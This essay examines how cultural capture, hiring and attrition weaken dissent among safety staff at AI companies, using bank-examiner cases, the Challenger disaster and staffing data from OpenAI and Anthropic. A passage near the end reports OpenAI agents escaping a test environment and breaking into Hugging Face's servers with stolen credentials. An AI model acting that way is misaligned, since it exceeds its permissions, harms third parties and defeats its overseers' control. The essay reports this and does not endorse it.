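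Buiter acknowledged a weakness in this kind of evidence. Falling share prices make people spend less, so a central bank with no sympathy for Wall Street might also cut rates in response. He thought the Fed had cut by more than this could justify, but the officials he criticised had judged the economics differently.

The law professor James Kwak (2014) argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that regulators absorb an industry's outlook because they are more likely to accept a position from people they see as members of their own group, people they look up to, and people they know. These influences matter most when a question is technical and the evidence is disputed, because the person making an argument is then easier to judge than the argument itself.

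Kwak also explains why cultural capture can be harder to undo than bribery. An official who sides with an industry for money would accept a better offer from its opponents. Someone who has adopted the industry's outlook often can't tell where it came from, so it is hard to change with either a better offer or a better argument.

### Identity, status and friendship in a working week

People can become loyal to a group even when its membership is arbitrary. In experiments that Kwak reviews, researchers sorted people into groups at random or by some trivial trait, and the participants then gave more money to members of their own group and trusted them more. Trainee officers in the Swiss army also trusted members of their own platoon more, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random.

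Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive mistook an employee of the bank's regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you," and named the regulator.

Daily work with colleagues can lead a safety researcher to defend her company without being asked. Suppose that on Monday she sits in a planning meeting where everyone, including her, talks about when "we" can ship. On Tuesday an outside academic criticises the company's tests, and she reads the criticism looking for mistakes.

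Loyalty to a cause can also make people stricter. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who probably had strong views about protecting the environment before they applied. A safety team could be similarly protected from its colleagues' influence if its members think of themselves more as safety researchers than as employees.

Status often carries over into matters unrelated to how a person earned it. Kwak mentions a society in which people listen more to great turtle hunters than to others on public affairs. Before the financial crisis, regulators who couldn't follow the mathematics of new risk models knew that famous economists endorsed the models.

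At an AI company, the people with the most status are often those who built the best models or predicted early how capable they would become. If one of them tells a safety researcher that a worrying result comes from a badly designed test, she has some reason to believe him, since he knows the model better than she does. But he may be no better than she is at predicting how people would misuse it.

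Friendship matters most between people who see each other often. Kwak cites a study of supermarket cashiers in which each worker's speed depended on how fast the colleagues directly behind her worked, because they could watch her. The effect disappeared when their shifts rarely overlapped.

Friendships with colleagues also help safety staff do their job. In NPR's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency*, the reporter Jake Bernstein says that examiners get information from a bank more easily if they are on good terms with its staff, but that these good relations can turn into deference. A safety researcher could face a similar problem if she asks an engineer for early access to a model as a favour, and the next day has to decide whether to recommend a delay that would spoil the launch he has worked towards for months.

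A person who does safety work at an AI company wrote in 2026 that colleagues who build the models hate release delays, but mind much less if safety research takes 5% of the computing power. If so, a safety researcher can stay on good terms with colleagues for most of the year, then lose a lot of goodwill by objecting to a single release. The same person thought it was quite possible to work at a company and disagree with what it does, but that people who are easily swayed by social pressure shouldn't take the job.

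Social influence can also make it easier to act on a financial interest. Kwak draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people adjust their beliefs to fit what they do. A regulator who sees her job as protecting ordinary people will feel uncomfortable siding with banks, unless she comes to believe that whatever helps banks helps ordinary people too. The equivalent belief at an AI company is that the world is safer if the company stays ahead of its less careful rivals.

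That belief may be correct, but colleagues can also talk each other into an exaggerated version of it. In *Scoop*, Mills's (2026) Axios interview about his resignation from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. He had worked at OpenAI, so he knew the rival his new colleagues feared. He also still owned OpenAI stock and had spent only four months at Anthropic, and he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

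### Bank examiners who worked inside the banks

The closest well-documented parallel to a safety team is a group of bank examiners whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed inside the banks they supervised. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim could ask anyone anything on condition that the results stayed secret, but a commission investigating the crisis published his report in 2011.

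According to ProPublica, Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, that seeking consensus weakened their findings, and that many staff thought supervisors deferred too much to the banks. One supervisor told him they saw "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job. Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, but he refused. He said staff had noticed risks building up before the crisis and had given long presentations about them, but none of those meetings ended in a decision to act. He urged the New York Fed to hire people who would speak up, even if some might be disruptive, and to grade employees on their willingness to contradict managers.

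Carmen Segarra seemed to be the kind of person Beim had in mind. She was a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, and the New York Fed placed her inside Goldman Sachs in late 2011. What she saw worried her, so she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations.

Some of the recordings concern a January 2012 deal in which Goldman agreed, for a fee, to hold some shares for the Spanish bank Santander for a few years. This made Santander look better capitalised than it was. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, thought the deal was legal but shady and wanted to press Goldman about it. The New York Fed's general counsel warned him against claiming powers the New York Fed didn't have. After the team questioned Goldman's executives, one examiner worried that pushing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals. The team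 then discussed sending a letter of concern that would not require Goldman to do anything. It isn't clear from the recordings whether they sent it.

Segarra's own examination led to a sharper dispute. She concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. According to her and another examiner, the specialists stationed at other banks agreed. A colleague then pointed out that Goldman's code of conduct had a section on the subject, and Silva spent much of a 40-minute meeting trying to get her to say that Goldman had a policy, but a poor one. She said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted the finding, but she would not change it herself. Silva fired her a week later, saying that the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her own judgment for everyone else's.

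The New York Fed replied that it had fired Segarra purely for her performance and that its staff had several ways to raise concerns. It rejected any suggestion that its supervision lacked integrity. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest and that Segarra was wrong. A judge threw out her lawsuit because the facts did not fit the law she had sued under, without deciding the rest of the dispute. Two compliance experts who read Goldman's code for ProPublica thought it fell short of the Fed's guidance. On the tapes, though, Segarra sometimes interrupts people, and some colleagues found her abrasive.

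Segarra never changed her mind, so her case is better evidence of pressure to keep quiet than of a changed outlook. The pressure also came from her own managers, one of whom advised her to sound less certain and to say "definitely" only when her colleagues agreed.

Silva had worked on Beim's investigation, so he knew its diagnosis well. He had also told his team that living through the panic of September 2008 still influenced his thinking, and had invited them to push back. Yet three years after the investigation, he pressed an examiner to soften a finding. This could mean that knowing about capture doesn't protect people from it. But Silva also had a practical reason. He thought he had lost the argument over Santander by overstating it, and he feared that claiming Goldman had no policy would undermine a good case that its policy was weak.

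At a Senate hearing on regulatory capture in November 2014, Dudley said the banking system was safer than it had been six years earlier, according to Marketplace's *Avoiding the ‘regulatory capture’ trap* (2014). He may well have been right, but examiners could still have deferred to banks. The Fed also announced a review of its supervision.

The problem doesn't seem to have been limited to one team. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found weaknesses in the Fed's ethics policies that could make them less effective against capture. In 2024 GAO reported similar problems at another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Examiners of two banks complained that managers at the agency changed their conclusions without consulting them or weren't open to other views.

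American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture': GAO* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) advised the FDIC to move its case managers to a different bank every few years, before relationships grew too close, and has since repeated the advice. An AI company can't easily copy this, because its safety staff have only one company to check. It could move them between product teams, but they would still have the same employer and mix with the same colleagues.

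### How small steps change a standard

Outlooks can also shift through a series of decisions that each look reasonable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the best-known case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The Space Shuttle's booster rockets had joints sealed with rubber rings. The engineers who designed the joints didn't expect hot gas to damage the rings, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage and decided that the seal still had enough safety margin, so the flights continued. As more flights came back with damaged rings, the engineers came to treat the damage as normal. In January 1986 a seal failed after a freezing night, and Challenger broke apart with seven people aboard.

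Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found little sign that people had knowingly risked the crew's lives. Most followed the rules and thought they were being careful, but what they considered acceptable had changed a little with each flight.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the disaster, criticised the reasoning behind one of those steps. On an earlier flight, gas had burned through a third of a ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the rings to burn at all. Feynman argued that any burning meant the engineers didn't understand the joint, so they had no grounds for assuming the next burn would be as shallow.

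Anand, Ashforth and Joshi (2004), in *Business as Usual*, asked how ordinary employees come to take part in corruption. Corruption is far worse than loosening a safety test, but the processes they describe could work in milder cases too. One is rationalisation, in which people find reasons to accept a doubtful practice. The other is socialisation, through which newcomers learn the practice and the reasons together. Newcomers often begin with a small step, which makes the next one harder to refuse because refusing would suggest that the first was wrong.

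The rationalisations they list are easy to imagine on a safety team, but each could sometimes be a good reason. The remarks in this table are invented.

| Rationalisation | How it might sound | When it would be a good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | "I report the results. Someone else decides." | The person deciding has seen all the results, including the doubts |
| Denying harm | "We've released four of these and nobody got hurt." | Any harm would have become visible by now |
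| Comparing with others | "Our competitors test far less than we do." | The company's test is good enough on its own |
| Higher loyalty | "If we fall behind, someone careless will lead." | A delay would really hand the lead to a more dangerous developer |

An invented example shows how this could happen to a safety threshold. A company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it correctly answers more than half of 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. One model gets 46 right, and its successor gets 54. A tester then notices that 12 of the questions have answers in ordinary textbooks and that the new model got all 12 right. The team drops those questions, which leaves the new model with 42 right out of 88, or 48%. Under the company's rule, it no longer needs the stronger safeguards.

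The tester had a point about the easy questions, because a model that repeats a textbook adds little danger. But the team had chosen the 50% threshold for a test that included those questions, so it should have reconsidered the threshold when it removed them. The next model scores 60%. The team argues, again reasonably, that written questions can't measure practical skill, and replaces them with a laboratory trial that will finish after the launch. An employee who joins the following month learns only that the company replaced a bad test with a better one.

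Both revisions came after a model had crossed the threshold, and both made release easier. That pattern is a warning sign, even though nobody lied and an outsider might approve either revision alone. If honest corrections were equally likely to tighten or loosen a standard, five in a row would all loosen it only about 3% of the time. However, a company that deliberately starts with cautious thresholds should expect to loosen them more often than it tightens them. The team could have asked whether it would have looked for textbook questions if the model had scored 40.

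### Learning or capture?

The main objection to the idea of capture is that insiders know things outsiders don't. A researcher might join a company convinced that its models hide dangerous abilities during tests, spend two years looking for examples and find hardly any. If she ends up closer to her colleagues' view, she may have changed her mind because of what she found.

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whom a reader questioned about accepting equity, announced in 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. In the announcement, he acknowledged that the company could be an echo chamber and that people readily absorb the views around them. But he would not rule out learning things that would bring him closer to his colleagues' outlook, because he saw no strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions in advance.

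He was right to refuse, because keeping such a promise could mean ignoring good evidence. He also left a public record of his starting views, so readers can ask him what changed them if they shift. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at the company.

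Kwak faced the same difficulty with bank regulators, writing in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (Kwak, 2013) that cultural capture was hard to distinguish from plain ideology. When critics asked how he could prove that it happened, he conceded the difficulty in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016), because regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them.

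Buiter's own career shows how hard it is to tell whether insiders have learned from their work or absorbed their employer's views. By 2013 he was chief economist at Citigroup, one of the largest American banks, and he told the Atlanta Fed that the country was entering a period of overregulation. He might have learned at Citigroup how much the new rules cost, or just picked up the bank's complaints. But in the same interview he called for banks to hold much more capital, which banks usually resist, so he had not adopted their whole outlook.

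#### Does the change follow new evidence?

An insider who changed her mind because she learned something should be able to name the result, argument or event that changed it. If her worry fades steadily over two years in which the evidence hardly changed, capture by the company becomes a more likely explanation.

Probability theory also limits how much reassurance she can expect. Suppose she joins believing there is a 30% chance that the company's safeguards will fail badly, and she is 80% sure that working there will lower her estimate to 20%. Her current estimate should equal the average of her possible later ones, so in the other 20% of cases her later estimate must average 70% (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%). If she can't imagine anything at work that would alarm her that much, either she should already be less worried or she expects to change her mind for reasons other than evidence.

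This calculation applies to one person's expectations and may not apply to groups in the same way. A whole team can reasonably become calmer after seeing the same reassuring results. But if each year's recruits become calmer whether that year's results were good or bad, learning from those results is a poor explanation for the change.

#### Can she explain it to outsiders?

A researcher who changed her mind because she learned something can usually tell a sceptic what it was, without the company's jargon. Confidentiality may stop her from sharing a result, but she can often describe the kind of evidence and say what would change her mind back. This is an imperfect test of whether she learned something or absorbed her colleagues' views, because some expertise is hard to put into words and clever people are good at defending views they picked up from friends.

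Asking her for the best case against her new view is more revealing. Kwak cites an experiment in which having to list the weaknesses in their own case eliminated self-serving bias among people playing the two sides of a lawsuit. If she can no longer give a fair account of the worry she had when she joined, she may no longer understand the reasons for it.

#### Do equally informed people without ties agree?

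Agreement among colleagues can feel like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20% chance that a safeguard is adequate, and that anyone who checks it is twice as likely to approve an adequate safeguard as an inadequate one. Five colleagues then tell her that the safeguard is fine. If each of them checked it independently, the odds that it is adequate rise from 1:4 to 32:4, a probability of 89%. If only one checked it and the other four trusted him, the odds rise only to 2:4, or 33%.

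The most informative way to check insiders' views is to compare them with those of people who have the same evidence but no ties to the company. Such people are rare, since outsiders usually depend on the company for access. But a company could give independent scientists the same test results its own staff used, and ask for their rating before they hear the staff's. If they reach the insiders' view, capture is a much less likely explanation for it. Similarly, Buiter used to criticise the United States for having several bank regulators with overlapping duties, but came to favour the overlap because at least one regulator is likely to notice what the others have stopped seeing.

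AI pessimists outside the companies can have ties of their own. Someone who works for a group that campaigns against advanced AI also has friendships, a salary and a reputation that depend on a shared belief, and could lose some of them by becoming less worried. A participant in the online discussion about equity made this point, but thought it reasonable to ask more of people whose company might destroy the world.

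The same uncertainty arises when someone becomes more alarmed after leaving a company. She may finally feel free to take seriously what she saw there, or she may be adopting the outlook of her new friends. The first explanation is more likely if her alarm rests on test results she saw before she left than if it began months later with no new evidence.

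## How do hiring and departures change who is left to object?

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider gave the best-known account of how hiring and departures alone can shift an organisation's outlook. In his model, people apply to organisations that seem to suit them, organisations hire applicants who resemble their existing staff, and employees who turn out not to fit leave. He called these stages attraction, selection and attrition, and expected them to make an organisation's members more and more alike.

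Schneider thought this would eventually harm the organisation too. *Do People Make the Place?* (Bretz, Ash and Dreher, 1988) summarises his argument that a workforce of similar people becomes worse at responding to threats, so the organisation stagnates and then declines unless somebody counteracts the trend.

Bretz and his co-authors tested the attraction stage and found only weak support for it. They measured 14 psychological needs in students, most of them close to graduation. Each student watched recruiting interviews for two invented employers, one that rewarded individual effort and one that rewarded cooperation, and then accepted a job offer from one of them. The two groups differed only in their need for achievement. The researchers had predicted that difference, but with 14 independent comparisons at the usual 5% standard, at least one difference would appear by chance about half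 the time. Neither employer stood for anything controversial, though, and a company that warns its own technology could destroy humanity probably has a stronger effect on who applies.

Other forces push organisations towards variety. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, report that mixed workforces can have more conflict and higher turnover, but that studies also link them to more innovation and better strategic decisions. Most of that research concerns differences in age, sex or training, so it is less informative about differences of opinion.

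### Fewer sceptics without any converts

Suppose a company has 100 staff, of whom 40 are sceptics, who doubt that it is careful enough, and 60 are content. Each year 30% of the sceptics leave, compared with 10% of the content staff. With no hiring, 28 sceptics and 54 content staff remain after one year, and about 20 and 49 after two. Even if nobody changes their mind, sceptics fall from 40% of the staff to 29% after two years and 16% after five.

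Real companies hire, so the result also depends on who the recruits are.

| Hiring policy | Sceptics after two years | Share after two years | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hiring | 20 of 68 | 29% | Approaches zero |
| Replace leavers; 40% of recruits are sceptics | 31 of 100 | 31% | 18% |
| Replace leavers; 10% of recruits are sceptics | 22 of 100 | 22% | 4% |
| Double the staff each year; 20% of recruits are sceptics | 82 of 400 | 21% | 17% |

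In the second row, recruiters keep hiring sceptics at the original rate, but the share of sceptics still falls by more than half in the long run because the average sceptic stays a little over three years, while the average content employee stays ten.

The last row is closest to a fast-growing AI company. The number of sceptics has doubled, so more people might notice a flaw in a safety test. But if five people chosen at random judge the flaw, the chance that at least two of them are sceptics has dropped from about two in three to 27%. That matters because the others will find a lone objector easier to dismiss than a pair.

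A company that surveyed its staff every year would see concern falling, and its managers might reasonably but wrongly conclude that they had reassured people.

### Who leaves first

Hirschman (1970) argued in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* that voice is "fatally weakened" when an organisation loses its most valuable members or the customers who care most about quality. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway. The customers who cared most about good service, and who might have complained most effectively, switched to lorries, but public money covered the railway's losses, so its managers felt little pressure to improve.

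Safety researchers with strong reputations can find other jobs easily, so they may leave early. If the company is growing fast and can replace them, its managers may hardly feel the loss.

Hirschman also thought that being able to leave can strengthen voice, because managers listen to people they are afraid of losing. OpenAI's staff used this leverage in November 2023, after the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought him back, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. He returned within days, and three directors who were focused on safety lost their seats. The threat worked because nearly everyone made it, so a dozen worried safety researchers have much less leverage unless the company badly needs their particular skills.

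People who gave up a lot to join may also be slow to object. Hirschman described immigrants to the United States who had sacrificed so much to come that they put off admitting any doubts. When they could no longer suppress those doubts, some objected with unusual force because they wanted the country to live up to its image. An employee who gave up an academic career to join a company with a mission might do the same.

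### OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team they had led, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported.

In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that only about 16 people were still working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or systems that could do most economically valuable work) by August, down from about 30. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company focused more on products. He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI risks, and said the company's communications and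 lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

Kokotajlo acknowledged that he couldn't speak for everyone who left, and some gave other reasons. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who moved to Anthropic that August, said a lack of support for alignment research was not why he was leaving. Miles Brundage, who led a team on AGI readiness, left in October and said he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. OpenAI then split his team's members among other teams, according to Fortune (2024). Public statements may also understate criticism, because OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company.

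OpenAI's leaders denied that they were neglecting safety. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that making a new technology safe for the first time isn't easy and that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record and considered rigorous debate about AI risks crucial. OpenAI had also set up a safety and security committee and added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. Kokotajlo himself said that some remaining researchers were doing similar work on other teams.

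Some of these people would have left anyway. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that OpenAI had kept 67% of the people it hired over two years, according to Fortune (2025). Even if a third of them left every year, only about 7 of the 30 safety staff would have left in eight months, half as many as Kokotajlo counted. His count is one critic's estimate, and he decided who belonged in the group, but it would have to be badly wrong for these losses to be ordinary turnover. Unusually high turnover doesn't prove that the most worried staff left first. When a team loses both of its leaders and the company dissolves it, people may leave because they no longer have the job they signed up for.

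Hiring reduced the group's share of the staff about as much as the departures did. OpenAI grew from 770 employees to 1,700 in the year after the boardroom crisis, according to Obsolete. The 30 safety researchers would have been about 4% of the smaller company, and the 16 who remained were about 1% of the larger one. If all 30 had stayed, they would still have fallen to less than 2%. (These figures leave out anyone who joined the company to work on AGI safety during the year.)

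Not everyone thought this was a loss. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun considered the fear of AGI overblown and believed AGI was decades away. That forecast looks much weaker now than it did in 2024, but their objection is sound in principle, because selection can make a group too worried as well as too relaxed. The departure of worried people shows only that the mix of views has changed.

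### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to former employees who spoke to Nolan. Most of Anthropic's early recruits shared that concern, so the company started with far more sceptics of AI than an ordinary technology company would have.

Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, and now has more than 5,000. If all 300 had been deeply worried about AI and had stayed, they would make up less than 6% of the company today. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates that in June 2026 sales and marketing was the largest group, at 36% of staff, followed by finance and operations at 35% and engineering at 29%. These figures don't show whether the safety staff have changed. Hiring salespeople needn't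 change the views of the people who test the models, though it may affect which views seem normal at the company.

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. Revelio Labs' headcounts suggest a median closer to a year, since Anthropic probably reached half its present size in about October 2025. On either estimate, most employees never worked at Anthropic when it was small.

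Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center" of the systems it builds. Neither side offered numbers, and people who left may be more critical than those who stayed.

Anthropic's early culture had its own pressure to agree. Ivan Vendrov joined in a junior role in late 2022, when about forty people worked in the office. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), he recalls someone saying at lunch that they were all there because they worried about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on.

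Vendrov doubted that the company's alignment research would work on more powerful systems. He found the leaders very responsive to criticism and his colleagues brilliant, but he couldn't win the arguments, so he suppressed his doubts and told himself to be more open-minded. He wrote from memory almost four years later, and warns that he chose emotionally intense moments and that his experience may not have been typical. Still, his account suggests that even when many employees worry about AI's dangers, they can find it hard to question the company's approach to them. Hiring from the safety community brings in people who take the danger seriously, but they may already agree that building frontier models is a good way to deal with it.

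The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still wants new hires to care about more than pay and asks them to tell any rival company they turned down why they did so, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). Recruits who tell a rival that it neglects safety put some pressure on it without working there. But the listing has made it harder to select people who care about more than pay, because applicants who mainly want the stock now have a strong reason to say that they came for the mission.

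### Leaving loudly or staying on

People who leave can still object, sometimes to a much larger audience. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw Jacob Coxon's posts when he resigned from Anthropic. His resignation also prompted a public reply from Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science there. Hubinger said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hirschman thought a sufficiently spectacular exit comes close to being a form of voice. Most people leave more quietly, and they soon lose access to new test results.

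Safety staff who stay keep their access, and might be in the room when the company decides whether to release a dangerous model. The value of staying depends partly on who would take the job otherwise. If 40% of the likely replacements are sceptics, a sceptic's resignation reduces the number of sceptics at the company by 0.6 on average, compared with 0.9 if only 10% are. So a sceptic has more reason to stay at a company that has stopped hiring other sceptics, provided that someone there still listens to her.

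Kokotajlo said he had learned useful things at OpenAI and had probably made a positive difference, but he wished he had left earlier. He also warned that the majority helps define what counts as a reasonable view inside a company. If he is right, departures affect the people who remain as well as the average view among staff. A sceptic whose allies have gone may start to doubt herself or keep quiet, and her silence then makes the next sceptic feel more isolated.

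### Too many of the field's people in one company

When a worried researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, as Leike and Schulman did in 2024, the field keeps the researcher's knowledge, but one company gains a larger share of the field's expertise. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and almost eleven times as likely to move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse, according to 2025 SignalFire figures reported by Fortune. Anthropic also kept 80% of its recent hires, more than either rival. These figures cover engineers in general, and nobody has published a similar count for safety researchers.

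When Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, he accepted that concentrating safety researchers in one place could encourage groupthink, make people less willing to criticise the company, and leave the whole field exposed if that company went wrong. He also accepted that some of them might do more good in government, at a nonprofit or at another AI company. But he saw advantages too, such as having more colleagues with the same focus, and thought his own work on Claude's character would be more useful there than elsewhere. Even if every recruit who reasons this way is right about her own case, the field can still end up too concentrated.

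Qualified outsiders who can check the company's judgments also become harder to find, because many may have close friends there or hope for a job offer. Some outsiders still object. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely to get everyone killed.

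### How to measure selection

To measure how much selection has changed its staff's outlook, a company would have to ask them the same questions every year and track individuals, including those who leave. Suppose 40 of its 100 employees are sceptics. During the year 20 people leave, including 12 sceptics, so 28 of the remaining 80 (35%) are sceptics. Four of those 28 then change their minds, which leaves 24 (30%). The company also hires 80 people, including 16 sceptics, and ends the year with 40 sceptics among 160 staff (25%).

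Departures, changed minds and hiring each lowered the share of sceptics by five percentage points. An ordinary staff survey would show only the total fall from 40% to 25%, and a count of sceptics would show no change.

The survey should also cover rejected applicants and people who turned down offers, to separate who applied from whom the company chose. It should report figures for safety staff separately, because a company-wide average could fall simply because the sales team grew. Jackson and Chung warn that researchers can mistake differences between occupations for differences between personalities. An outside body should hold the answers, because few people will tell their employer frankly that they think it is reckless. Combining data from several companies would also help, as one team of 30 is too small to distinguish a pattern from chance.

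No AI company appears to have published data like these, but collecting them is feasible. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. They could track employees' views in a similar way. If an outside body recorded the views of Anthropic's staff before their next chance to sell stock, it could see whether the most worried employees leave first once they have the cash to do so.

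## Have insiders objected when it mattered?

Until a company runs surveys like these, the best evidence of whether its staff will object is what they have already done. Five episodes between November 2023 and November 2026 are fairly well documented. The objectors stood to lose a lot in some episodes and almost nothing in others. In the earliest episode, most of the objectors stood to gain.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

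OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with its members. By Monday night, more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. They said they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to reinstate him.

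The staff were objecting to the people whose job was to keep the company in check. OpenAI's directors ran a nonprofit and owed their duty to its mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, rather than to investors.

Most signers also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from employees at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times the price in a sale earlier that year. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million in the spring could hope to sell them for about $3 million, but probably not if Altman and most of the staff left. Objecting therefore had a negative cost in the formula used earlier, because the signers expected to be richer if they won.

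The pending sale can't explain every signature, though. Altman had put the headcount at 375 in January 2023, so at least 395 of the 770 employees had joined since then. OpenAI still had a twelve-month vesting cliff, so none of those people could yet own shares from their grants. Fewer than 70 employees didn't sign, so at least 325 people signed with nothing to sell in the tender offer a few weeks away, though they still had future grants to protect.

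Distrust of the board probably mattered a great deal. The directors never gave the staff a detailed explanation. According to the letter, they had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Emmett Shear, the board's interim chief executive, said publicly that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that later investigated for OpenAI also concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety. An employee who was very worried about AI would have had to side with the board without knowing whether it shared her worry.

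Social pressure is harder to judge from outside. That December, Business Insider reported, citing an employee, that long-serving staff with the most equity had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late on Sunday night to ask them to sign. Once nine in ten people have signed, those who haven't stand out. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in a 2024 podcast interview that staff had heard of only two options, Altman's immediate return or the end of the company. She thought that some had the share sale in mind, that others loved their team or feared losing their job, and that many were afraid to go against Altman. Toner had good reason to prefer explanations other than her own board's mistakes, but she did not attribute the staff's support for Altman to money alone.

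Safety staff may have hesitated more than other employees. A participant in an online discussion at the time claimed that most of OpenAI's superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had not signed at first. But Sutskever did sign, even though he had voted as a director to fire Altman, and Leike called on the board to resign.

Money, loyalty, peer pressure and distrust all favoured signing, so the letter doesn't show which of them led employees to sign. It does show that employees were bold and organised enough to challenge the people in charge within a weekend, but not whether they would do the same for a cause that made them poorer. Some who cared about safety came away pessimistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI the following spring, told Fortune that his concerns about its culture began before the crisis, and he saw the loss of three safety-focused directors as a turning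 point.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. Within about a week, staff across the industry were signing a petition.

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) begins with the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Its signers see a real risk that AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control it, and they say that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development. Governments and companies could later use these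 tools to slow development, but the statement doesn't ask any company to pause or to delay a model.

The petition had 1,134 signatures by 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and the count later reached 1,171. OpenAI employees supplied 394 of them, about a third, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that October. OpenAI already had 1,700 employees in 2024, so fewer than a quarter of its staff signed, compared with more than nine in ten in 2023. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the petition, never got round to it, or been reluctant to put their names to it.

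Fear of the boss probably deterred few employees from signing, because senior executives signed too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed along with several co-founders. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, as well as Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the petition, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. Google's account had not commented, though the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, had proposed an international body with similar powers two weeks earlier.

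At Meta, signing meant contradicting the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who posted the same day that preaching doom and centralising control over AI was the greater danger. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, had signed anyway. Other critics suspected that companies afraid of losing their lead were trying to change the rules through regulation. This suspicion is reasonable, because a limit on the whole industry's speed would help whoever is ahead when it starts, but it applies better to executives than to the hundreds of ordinary researchers who signed.

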